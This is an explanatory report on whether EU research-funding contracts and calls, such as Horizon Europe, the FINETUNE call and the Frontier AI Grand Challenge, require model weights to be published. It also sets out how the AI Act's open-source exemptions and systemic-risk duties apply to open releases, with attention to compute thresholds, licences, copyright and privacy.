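# Open-science funding mandates and release restrictions on systemic-risk AI models

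## Open models, public funders and the AI Act: the background

In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, to build an AI model. In *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), it described an "openly available" model with more than 400 billion parameters that will cover all 24 official EU languages and compete with the world's most advanced systems. The Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) sets the prize at up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of Europe's public supercomputers for one year. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, expects to release the model within a year, according to CNA's *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*.

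A model of that size may also fall under the strictest model rules in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act eases some duties for open-source models, but not for those it classes as posing systemic risk. A public funder can therefore require a project to release a model openly while the Act imposes its full set of duties on that project. Whether the two obligations conflict depends on what each text requires and on what people can do with a model once it is public.

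### Weights, training compute and mixture-of-experts models

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are for practical purposes the same as its "parameters". The weights start with random values. During training, a computer works through a huge collection of text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. It predicts each next token, compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of such steps, the weights hold what the model has learned, and the model can run without the training data. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can use the model or change it by training it further on new examples.

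Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations, has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) presents this threshold as an initial figure for capturing the leading models of the time, which only a handful of companies were developing.

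Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb: about six operations per weight per token, two of them to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For N weights and D tokens,

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

If developers train a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and the model uses all its weights on every token, the standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is well over the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

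Many very large models do not use all their weights at once, however. In a mixture-of-experts model the developers divide most of the weights into blocks, the "experts", and add a small routing component that picks a few blocks for each token while the others stay idle. The weights that do take part are the active parameters, and it is their number, not the total, that goes into the formula as N. If 40 billion of the 400 billion are active, the same 15 trillion tokens take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. (All 400 billion still have to fit in memory, so the model is cheap to train for its size but not cheap to house.)

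The Commission's competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, steered applicants towards this design. The Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), listed modular designs such as mixture-of-experts among the technical benchmarks, alongside the minimum of 400 billion parameters. The parameter count therefore does not settle the model's legal class. AI World (2026) states that a European model at frontier scale would cross the systemic-risk line, but without the number of active parameters and the size of the training set, one can conclude only that it might.

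### Open-weight, fully open, and why release is final

People use "open source" for models that differ in how much their makers publish. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. With the weights alone, a hospital or ministry can run the model on its own machines and adapt it, but it cannot check which texts the model was trained on. Researchers need the data and code to repeat the training or trace a fault to its origin.

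The AI Act's notion of openness is close to open weights. Under *Recital 102*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model counts as highly transparent and open if its weights and information on its architecture and usage are public. The recital does not list training data. OpenEuroLLM, a research consortium that builds models for European languages, uses a broader definition in *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, where "truly open" includes data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics. EUROPA falls somewhere between the two for now. The competition named open weights and architecture, while CNA reported that Sharka has promised a fully open-source and reproducible model, and reproducing a model requires access to its data. Domyn also plans to gather data from institutional partners and governments, and some of that data may be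 hard to publish.

A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them and thousands of people have copied the file. If it offers the model only as an online service, it keeps the weights on its own servers and can monitor for misuse, block customers, fix safeguards quickly or switch the model off. After publishing the weights, it can still close the download page, release a better version and sue over licence breaches, but the old version keeps working on every machine that holds it. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model and change its safeguards. Over time, the old version loses only its lead over newer models.

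The AI Act is meant to get providers to contact the regulator early, especially if they plan an open-source release, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. Publishing the weights is also irreversible for the provider, whereas a decision to withhold them can be changed later.

### Who pays, who regulates and who builds

One of the Commission's two roles here is as a funder. It pays for research and development through EU programmes and runs competitions such as the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which it organised through the EU-funded project AI-BOOST. The computing time comes from the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a legal and funding body in which the EU and participating countries pool resources for supercomputers. EuroHPC had procured 12 machines across Europe by February 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

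The Commission regulates providers of general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Their duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned safety, security and independent evaluation; others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. In serious cases the office can restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This power works well against an online service, but is much less effective once people have downloaded a model's weights.

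Consortia of companies, universities and research institutes build the models. OpenEuroLLM is a research project, while the Frontier AI Grand Challenge required a private company to take the lead, and EUROPA pairs Domyn with Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft. The consortium members sign the funding terms, and usually at least one of them will also be the model's provider under the AI Act. If the two sets of rules conflict, the members bear the consequences, not the Commission.

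Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, makes open science a legal obligation, though a fairly narrow one. *Open science in Horizon Europe*, a guide from the Commission's research executive agency (REA), lists two mandatory practices: open access to publications, and open access to research data on the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Beneficiaries may keep data closed for reasons such as commercial exploitation, privacy or security rules, if they explain why in their data management plan. The programme only recommends early and open sharing of other outputs, but applicants who commit to the recommended practices can expect a higher evaluation score. Individual calls can also set their own conditions. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, for example, required open weights and architecture.

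The AI Act's model rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The rules bind the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model for download counts as placing it on the market. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's questions and answers on the rules state that providers of qualifying open-source models may skip the documentation but not the copyright policy or the summary. Providers lose this exemption if the model crosses the 10^25 threshold, unless they persuade the Commission that it should not be classed as a systemic-risk model. They also lose it if the Commission designates the model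 as a systemic-risk model on other grounds. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, with tens of models expected to pass it within months, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex.

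### Three questions that often run together

Arguments about open models and public money tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether a funder's mandate covers model weights, whether the AI Act forbids the open release of a systemic-risk model or only makes it more burdensome, and whether open release is wise. Answering one does not settle the others. Lawyers can answer the first two from the texts of the mandate and the Act, but the third requires evidence about what people do with released models.

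Whether an open-science mandate covers model weights depends on the call. The general Horizon Europe terms concern publications and research data, and weights fit neither category neatly. REA defines research data as facts or numbers that researchers collect to examine and reason from. Weights are numbers, but a training run produces them, and they are used mainly to make a program work. However, REA also tells beneficiaries in its guide to deposit the outputs and tools that others need to validate a publication's conclusions, and for a paper about a model, that could well include the model.

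A call condition can remove the doubt, but not every call has one. Winners of the EU's earlier Large AI Grand Challenge, for models of at least 30 billion parameters, could either release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. A winner could therefore keep the weights private and still honour the contract. The challenge also used "open-source licence" in a different sense from the Act, whose relief requires a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence for non-commercial use only would hardly meet that description.

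The AI Act burdens the open release of systemic-risk models but does not forbid it. Under *Recital 104*, as the European Commission reproduces it, an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt the provider of such a model from its obligations. The drafters would not have needed that sentence if they had meant to ban these releases. The Commission's list of extra duties also contains no ban on publishing weights.

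A regulatory burden can still determine whether a particular model is released openly. A provider that must reduce systemic risks may see no way to comply except to withhold the weights if outsiders can strip its safeguards with a little retraining. Other duties fit open models awkwardly. Protecting the weights against theft, for example, matters a great deal before release but little once they are public. The practical burden therefore depends partly on technical facts about safeguards that the Act does not contain.

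The contracts and the Act do not establish whether open release is wise. The case for it rests on research access and on independence from foreign suppliers, and the second already matters in practice. Italy and Czechia have restricted remote use of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek while allowing copies that run on local machines, CNA reported, and this compromise is possible only because DeepSeek published its weights. The case against open release is that developers lose control over safeguards and cannot recall a model once it is out. How serious these drawbacks are depends on the marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with available models and other tools. A European model that is less capable than existing open models probably adds little risk, but one that is better at finding software vulnerabilities or guiding work with pathogens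 could add a lot. Training compute is a poor guide to which kind of model a funder has paid for.

Confusing the questions leads to bad arguments on both sides. A developer may cite a grant condition as evidence that release is safe, though the funder may never have examined the risk. A critic may read the loss of the open-source exemption as a judgment that powerful models should stay closed, though legislators decided only that openness does not replace testing and risk reduction. The legal tests also miss some cases. A small model that can supply specialised, dangerous information could be trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, avoid triggering the extra duties, fall under a strict funding-call condition and still be unsafe to publish.

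The first question has a fairly clear answer for EUROPA, because the competition named the weights. The answer to the second depends on figures for active parameters and training data. There is no direct evidence yet on the third, since the organisers set the openness condition in February 2026, when there was no model to evaluate.

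## What the funding contracts require to be published

The terms of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge name open weights, so EUROPA has little to interpret. Most teams with Horizon Europe money sign a general contract whose open-science rules do not mention weights. Whether such a team may keep its model private depends on which of the contract's categories a model falls under and on what the Commission added in the specific call.

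### Article 17 and Annex 5 of the Horizon Europe agreement

Horizon Europe grants follow a standard text, the model grant agreement, which calls the organisations that sign it "beneficiaries". Article 17 of the current version, the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), deals mostly with publicity. Beneficiaries must promote the project, show the EU flag and inform the funder before any announcement they expect to have a major media impact. The article refers them to Annex 5 for specific rules, including the open-science duties.

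The widest of these duties requires beneficiaries to make all their results public as soon as feasible, subject to intellectual property, security rules and "legitimate interests". A beneficiary that plans to publish must give the others 15 days' notice, unless they have agreed otherwise. Any beneficiary that can show publication would significantly harm its interests can delay it until the team has taken steps to protect those interests.

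The rule for peer-reviewed papers is the strictest. By the day of publication, beneficiaries must deposit a copy in a trusted repository, an online archive that meets certain quality standards, and make it immediately available to everyone. The licence must normally allow any reuse with credit to the authors. Commercial interests do not justify an exception, but nothing obliges beneficiaries to include trade secrets in a paper.

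The rules for research data are less strict. Under the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", beneficiaries must deposit all of it but open only what they can. The European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025), a user guide to the contract, explains that depositing data does not mean opening it. A team can restrict access to a deposited dataset, so that other researchers can see that it exists but cannot read it. The first version of the data management plan is normally due within six months of signature, and the team updates it when circumstances change, such as when it decides to apply for a patent.

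### Who may keep data closed, and what a breach costs

The European Commission accepts several reasons for closing data: commercial exploitation, privacy, security rules, confidentiality, trade secrets, intellectual property, the EU's competitive interests, other legitimate interests of the beneficiary, and conflict with other duties under the grant. Danger to the public is not listed by name. The nearest item is "security rules", but in the agreement these mainly concern sensitive and classified information. The wording is loose enough that a team fearing misuse of its data could argue that its legitimate interests or "other constraints" cover the case. Citing commercial value would be easier, since the Commission provides a worked example.

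The beneficiaries make the decision themselves. They give the funder their reasons in the data management plan, but the open-science rules do not require them to ask permission first.

If a grant recipient breaks these rules, the funder may reduce the grant, though Article 17 of the European Commission's model agreement does not specify by how much. Under the agreement's chapter on non-compliance, the funder can also suspend payments, terminate the agreement and claim damages, and it recovers any overpayment. These penalties are serious for a university department, but a company whose model is worth more than its grant may accept a reduction to keep the weights private.

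### Whether weights are data, results or a tool for validation

There is some basis for arguing that the data rule covers weights. The rule applies to digital research data "generated in the action", and weights are digital numbers that a training project generates. The Commission also counts re-used data as generated once a team has systematically processed or modified it, and one could describe training as a complex way of processing text. *Annex 5 Specific rules* (2022), an earlier copy of the annex, lends some support by defining open access as free online access to "research outputs", a category that includes more than data.

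In the annotations, however, the European Commission divides research outputs into publications, data and "other engineered outcomes and processes", and puts models in the last group with software, algorithms and workflows. It classifies models the same way in its advice on data management, where it encourages but does not require beneficiaries to manage such outputs like data. Beneficiaries have to provide open access to models only if the call requires it.

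This leaves a small gap, because the Commission does not define "model" in that list. The word could mean a climate simulation or a set of equations as easily as a language model, and a lawyer might argue that the model is the architecture and the weights are an accompanying data file. That argument is strongest where researchers study the weights themselves. If a team saves the weights every thousand training steps and publishes a paper on how they change, the saved copies are the material it studied, so they very likely count as research data. For a project that trains a model for people to use, the Commission's grouping seems the more natural reading.

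Weights are much easier to classify as "results". The Commission defines research outputs as results to which a team can give online access, and it lists models among them, so a model is a result and the duty to disseminate applies. But beneficiaries may choose the format, and the Commission names a website, a conference presentation and a peer-reviewed paper as standard forms. A consortium can satisfy the duty by publishing a good technical paper about its model. If the consortium needs to protect the result as a trade secret, it must not disseminate it at all.

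Classing weights as results also makes them subject to an access right that has little to do with open science. The European Commission's model agreement requires beneficiaries that have received funding to give EU institutions royalty-free access to their results for developing, implementing and monitoring EU policies, but only for non-commercial and non-competitive use. On its face, this right would let the Commission obtain the weights of a Horizon-funded model for policy work even if the consortium never releases them to the public.

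The third reading treats the model as something that others need in order to check a paper. Suppose a team reports that its model answers 80% of a set of medical questions correctly. Nobody can verify the figure without running the model, so the model is plainly a tool needed for validation. What the beneficiaries owe by default, however, is information about the tool. According to the European Commission's annotations, they should describe it in detail, explain how to access it and mention any dependence on commercial products. The research agency's guide, which tells beneficiaries to deposit such tools, goes further than the contract does. (The annotations also ask for the tool's "potential parameters". Since people use that word for weights as well, the phrase could look like a demand to publish them, but it comes in a list of descriptive details such as the version and almost certainly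 means settings.)

A funding call can extend this duty from providing information to providing access. The access may be digital or physical, and the beneficiaries can still require a confidentiality agreement. They could let a reviewer run the model on servers they control, or in a locked room, without handing over the file.

The general terms do not force a team to publish weights under any of these readings. If weights are data, the team can keep them closed for commercial reasons and explain why in its plan. If they are results, a paper is enough, and if they are a validation tool, a description is enough. The annotations are guidance and the signed agreement prevails over them, but it would be awkward for the Commission to require what its own guide only recommends.

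The general text makes one exception, for public emergencies. If the call activates it and the funder makes a request, beneficiaries must immediately deposit any research output, including models, and open it to everyone. The Commission intends to use this clause broadly and notes that it may already apply to all calls under a work programme, such as the one for 2023–2024. If open access would conflict with a beneficiary's legitimate interests, the beneficiary can instead license the output, on fair and reasonable terms, to organisations that need it to deal with the emergency. The duty can last until four years after the project ends. In a pandemic, the Commission could use the clause to request the release of a biology model, one of the kinds of model whose release worries people most. Licensing the model to selected organisations instead would then be valuable for safety as well as for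 profit.

### The FINETUNE call and OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM works under different terms because its money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the deployment of digital technology. The programme's standard agreement has no open-science section and does not include the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". It generally requires results to be disseminated, with the usual exceptions for intellectual property, security rules and legitimate interests, and refers to any terms added by the call.

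Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026), in *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, report that Digital Europe funding obliges OpenEuroLLM to make its model available for commercial use. They do not name the call, but it is almost certainly DIGITAL-2024-AI-06-FINETUNE. The European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), which contains this call, describes a project to produce one open-source language model covering all official EU languages, with a grant agreement due to be signed in February 2025. The call's €25 million budget was also the maximum for a single project, so it could fund only one grant of that size.

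The European Commission asked for much more to be published in this call than in the general Horizon terms. The funded project was to release its model "under an open licence" and make all relevant components available, "such as properly anonymized training datasets, algorithms, and model weights". The list of deliverables repeats these three items. The topic text does not specify which open licence to use, and it mentions algorithms but does not name the training code.

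However, under the next sentence in the call, a European entity will license the model and its components to "European actors meeting the necessary conditions" because of security concerns. The entity must have its seat in the EU and must not be controlled from outside it. The Commission suggested a few candidates for this role, including an existing EU platform for sharing AI tools, but did not specify the conditions licensees would have to meet.

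Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with an open licence. An ordinary open-source licence lets anyone in the world use a model without an identity check. A model that one body licenses only to approved Europeans is under controlled access, however generous the terms, and would probably fail the AI Act's test for an open-source licence. Later in the call, the European Commission confirms that limits on transfers and licensing apply to the topic. Under the Horizon version of such limits, beneficiaries need the funder's approval before they license results to anyone in a country outside the eligible list. If the Digital Europe version works the same way, beneficiaries might need approval to put the weights on a public download site.

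The passages are consistent if the European entity is the formal owner or host and issues an ordinary open licence. The topic's title, which refers to an "open-source European foundation model", supports this reading, as does OpenEuroLLM's commitment to full openness, which Drabczyk and Tarkowski confirm. If the narrower reading is right, some of that openness is the consortium's own choice, and the contract would have allowed a more restricted release. On either reading, the consortium has to share the weights outside its own membership, and publishing a paper about the model would not be enough.

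Beneficiaries probably have to release the model weights even though the Commission's summary of legal terms answers "No" under "additional dissemination obligations". The weights are among the outcomes the project exists to deliver, and the project's milestones and deliverables go into Annex 1 of the grant agreement, the description of the work. A consortium that trained the model but withheld the weights would therefore have failed to carry out the project properly, even if the general dissemination duty, with its exception for legitimate interests, allowed it to withhold them.

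The European Commission can reduce the final grant for improper implementation, and the consortium must repay any earlier payments that exceed the reduced amount. Projects under this call normally receive about 80% of the grant in advance, which would be €20 million for a full grant of €25 million.

The topic description does not name any circumstance in which a consortium may withhold the weights. It does call for attention to the model's security, with tests "in compliance with the future AI Act" (the call came out in February 2024, before the Act was in force). The success indicators include validation of the model's safety through appropriate testing and its score on a transparency index. The Commission did not set a pass mark for the safety tests or explain what should happen if the model does badly on them. A consortium with bad results would have no rule for choosing between the deliverable,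 which requires it to provide the weights, and the testing duty, which suggests caution. Its practical option would be to ask the Commission to amend the agreement.

Under the general Horizon terms, the beneficiary can decide to withhold a model and at most has to explain why. The main difference when a call makes the weights a deliverable is that the beneficiary needs the funder's consent to withhold them. However, FINETUNE does not clearly remove all of the beneficiary's freedom to withhold, because its security sentence may allow release to a limited group.

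### Other calls and the next research programme

The Large AI Grand Challenge of 2023–24, funded by Horizon Europe, gave its winners more choice, since they could publish their findings instead of a model. Winners who chose this took on little extra, because the general Horizon terms already require something close to it. The licence for those who did release a model was non-commercial, which would have defeated the purpose of FINETUNE, to give small European companies a model to build products on. Within about a year, the Commission backed both of these efforts to produce large "open-source" models, although they were incompatible in what they would let users do with the models.

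The Challenge was also a competition. When a funded project runs a competition, the project's members sign the grant agreement and answer to the funder. The European Commission's annotations describe other participants' obligations as indirect, meaning that the signatories must ensure that everyone else complies with the agreement. In practice, the competition's terms are the ones that matter for a winner.

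The general agreement is the starting point for ordinary Horizon calls. A consortium funded under HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-03-01, a Horizon call on large AI models, can rely on the freedom to withhold described above unless the call's own conditions remove it. That depends on whether the weights appear as a condition or a deliverable, not on labels such as "open" or "trustworthy" in the call's title.

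The 2028–2034 research programme will affect new grants much more than models already under way. Grant agreements are contracts, and even within the present programme the European Commission applies some new rules only to agreements signed after a certain version. A model trained on a 2026 grant and released in 2029 would normally stay under the 2026 terms. If the new programme keeps the present categories, the same doubts about weights will remain. The drafters could remove most of them in a sentence or two by naming trained weights as a type of output and stating whether open access to them is required, recommended or decided in each call.

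### Copyright, privacy and the training data

FINETUNE also calls for the training datasets to be published. These are harder to publish than weights because most of the text belongs to other people. Developers of large language models usually start from web crawls, which are mass copies of public web pages, and most of those pages are under copyright even though they are free to read.

To train models, some developers rely on EU copyright law's two exceptions for text and data mining. Under Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive, research organisations and heritage institutions may, for scientific research, copy works to which they have lawful access and keep the copies to verify results. Article 4 allows anyone to copy for any purpose, but rights holders can opt out, and the miner may not keep the copies once the mining is over. Both exceptions cover making and using copies, but neither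 clearly allows a team to share its collection with others.

Drabczyk and Tarkowski held eight interviews with people from seven initiatives, most of which build language models. The researchers' organisations, Centrum Cyfrowe and Open Future, campaign for wider access to knowledge, and the interviewees have an obvious interest in lighter rules, so the study is better evidence of how developers behave than of what the law requires. The interviewees named uncertainty about the two exceptions as their biggest legal problem. According to the study's summary, all but one of the projects that use the exceptions chose Article 4, although research institutions run them. The descriptions of the projects look more mixed. PLLUM in Poland and SOOFI in Germany moved to Article 4, but OpenEuroLLM and GAMS, a Slovenian project, rely on Article 3. OpenEuroLLM also respects opt-outs, although Article 3 does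 not require it to.

PLLUM and SOOFI chose Article 4 because they meant to release models that companies could also use, and they doubted whether a model intended for commercial use still counted as scientific research. An unnamed interviewee in the study attributed the same choice to the Digital Europe requirement that outputs be commercially usable. A project that chooses Article 4 gives up the right to keep its data after the mining ends, and with it any realistic chance of publishing that data. If these developers are right, the funder's demand for commercially usable weights makes its demand for open training data harder to meet. The study argues that such caution is unnecessary because Article 3 already allows research organisations to publish weights under open terms, and it asks the legislator to say so.

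HPLT, a project that cleans web-crawl data for training, shows what this costs. It spent €6 million on removing duplicates and poor text, and ended up with 50 terabytes in 200 languages. Lawyers cannot say with confidence whether it may share the result, so other teams have to repeat much of the work. Under the Horizon agreement, a cleaned crawl like this would count as generated data, because the team has systematically processed material that already existed. The duty to deposit and open it therefore applies, but so does the exception for intellectual property, and the dataset can stay closed. (The exception works in the other direction as well. The climate repository in the study asked an EU-funded project for data, and the project refused to provide it for model training despite its obligation to share research outcomes.)

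On paper, FINETUNE gives a consortium less room to withhold data, because it lists the datasets as a deliverable and the topic text contains no exception for copyright. But a grant agreement cannot give a consortium rights that belong to newspapers or novelists. A team that cannot lawfully publish its corpus can publish its filtering code and a list of sources, which would let others rebuild a similar dataset, though not the same one, because web pages change and disappear.

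Developers can avoid much of the problem by training only on openly licensed texts. The French company Pleias does this, accepting that its models may be less capable, and publishes the data, the training process and the weights. Developers can also negotiate access to protected works. After two years of talks, Slovenia's National Library agreed in June 2026 to open its digitised collection to the developers of GAMS, on condition that they return the datasets to the library, which can then offer them to other research projects.

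Drabczyk and Tarkowski also report wide agreement among publicly funded developers that they must share at least the weights. The contract texts do not support this as a general rule, and GPT-NL, a Dutch model in the study, is a counterexample. Its code and data are open, but its makers license the model itself, free for research and for a fee to businesses. They need the income to keep developing it, and they assume that Dutch competition law would not let them put a publicly funded model on the market for free. Slovenian law, by contrast, requires the GAMS team, separately from its contract, to open technology developed with public money. The duty to publish weights therefore varies with national law as well as with the funding call.

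Privacy also limits the publication of training data. Web crawls contain many names, addresses, complaints and old forum posts. The Horizon agreement accepts data protection as a valid reason to keep such data closed. In FINETUNE, the European Commission instead asked for "properly anonymized" datasets. Data is anonymous only if nobody can reasonably identify the people in it, and deleting names is often not enough. For example, an article about a small-town mayor who resigned after an illness identifies her even without her name. Nobody can read trillions of words to check for such cases, and automatic filters will miss some. The topic text does not specify what a consortium should publish if it cannot anonymise its data to this standard.

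Both problems may extend to the weights, because language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text and reproduce them word for word. One team in Drabczyk and Tarkowski's study assumes that the extent of this memorisation is technically unsettled, and knows of no training method that reduces it. A tool from the Allen Institute for AI can compare a model's output with its training data, but detecting works whose authors have opted out would require a database of those works, and none exists. If a model can reproduce a protected article or somebody's medical history, publishing its weights gives others a way to extract that text, even when the consortium has kept the dataset closed.

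## What the AI Act exempts, and what applies above the systemic-risk threshold

A consortium that publishes its model's weights has duties under the AI Act as well as under its funding contract, even if the download is free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out who has these duties and when. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

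The coordinator is usually the provider of a consortium's model, although in some cases the Commission may treat the whole consortium as the provider. The website that hosts the download is not the provider. One university or company may have to answer to the regulator for a model that a dozen partners built, so the partners should agree before training who will do the compliance work and who would pay a fine.

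Almost every ambitious language model falls under these rules. As a rough test, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters reaches that figure after about 2.4 trillion tokens.

### Duties by class of model

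| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Systemic-risk model, under any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office, on request: Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model: Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy: Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content: Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
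| Authorised representative in the EU: Article 54 | Only for providers outside the EU | No, under Article 54(6) | Only for providers outside the EU |
| Notification to the Commission: Article 52 | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing: Article 55(1)(a) | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks: Article 55(1)(b) | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents: Article 55(1)(c) | No | No | Yes |
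| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure: Article 55(1)(d) | No | No | Yes |

The documentation exemption is in paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 53*, and Article 54(6) contains an equivalent exemption from appointing an authorised representative. The legislators reasoned that a published model is already fairly transparent. They kept the copyright policy and the training-data summary compulsory because an open release may reveal little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright.

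### The 10^25 presumption and how to contest it

Article 51 uses training compute to identify systemic-risk models because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold itself through a delegated act, a type of follow-up law.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models doubted in 2025 that the threshold would work for long. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the rules assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models will cross the threshold within a few years. If those estimates are right, a university consortium could have to follow rules designed for a few of the richest AI companies.

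Besides the main training run, providers must count the compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, including samples they discard. If they generate 100 samples and train on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and, where a small model learns from a larger one, the training of the larger model. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

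Compute used to generate synthetic data need not count towards the threshold if the data is publicly accessible. Read literally, this favours fully open projects, because a team that publishes its synthetic data could stay below the threshold while a closed team with the same training run would cross it. However, the European Commission's reason for the exemption is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data, which fits poorly with data a team generated itself and can easily identify. A project near the threshold would be wise to ask the AI Office before relying on the exemption.

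A project can also exceed the threshold by building on another developer's model. Suppose a consortium takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it for a further 3 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, whoever modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, and here it uses 37.5%. The consortium would also have to count the original training compute, which would bring its total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold even though neither developer used that much.

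ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because teams reserve computing time for large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the Commission should learn about the model before its weights exist.

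When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, mainly benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model that needs them still poses systemic risks. The duties continue until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

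This procedure suits a European model that is large but behind the leaders. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the standard rises as they improve. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have a fair case. EUROPA's case would be awkward because Domyn would have to persuade the Commission, as regulator, that the model does not compete with the world's most advanced systems, after the Commission, as funder, announced that it will.

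The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of registered users. User numbers would be a poor measure of an open-weight model's reach, because companies can run a downloaded model without registering. After designation, a provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and it must give new reasons.

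Designation closes only part of the gap for small but dangerous models, because it applies only to general-purpose ones. In its guidelines, the Commission treats models that can only forecast the weather or play chess as out of scope, even if training them took 10^24 FLOP. A model that only designs proteins would probably be out of scope too, however useful it might be for making a toxin.

### The licence test below the threshold

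For open-weight models not classed as posing systemic risk, the exemption from the documentation requirements depends largely on the licence. If the licence withholds the right to obtain, use, modify or distribute the model, the provider must produce the documentation.

The European Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence: a limit to non-commercial or research use, a ban on redistribution, and a requirement to get an extra licence for services with many users or a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The provider may sell optional services but may not make money from access to the model, so it cannot require a support contract or offer the model only through a paid or advertising-funded platform. Collecting users' personal data also counts as making money from access, unless it is done only for the model's security.

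A provider loses the AI Act's exemption if its funder insists on a non-commercial licence, as the Large AI Grand Challenge did for winners who released a model. The Dutch model GPT-NL does not qualify either, because it is free for researchers but not for businesses, which the Commission lists as a form of monetisation. The narrow reading of the FINETUNE call, under which one body licenses the model only to approved European actors, has a similar problem. The Commission lets providers verify users for safety and security reasons, but does not let them discriminate unfairly between users, for example by country of origin.

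A provider may keep the exemption while verifying users and prohibiting uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the prohibitions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. (This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the guidelines, which allows no restrictions on use except those on attribution and on the terms for sharing.) User checks do little to contain a model, however, because the licence must let anyone who passes the check give the model to others, who can download that copy without a check.

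### What the lost exemption costs

Losing the exemption itself changes little for a fully open European project. Article 54 requires only providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative, so for an EU-based coordinator, the loss adds only the documentation requirements. A Swiss or British coordinator would also need a representative.

According to the European Commission, the technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, computing resources and energy consumption. A project that publishes its data, code and training reports has already disclosed most of this, though it may have to work out the energy figure. Annex XI also requires a systemic-risk provider to describe its evaluations and adversarial tests, which Article 55 already requires it to carry out. The information for companies that build on the model overlaps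 heavily with what an exempt provider must publish about the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements.

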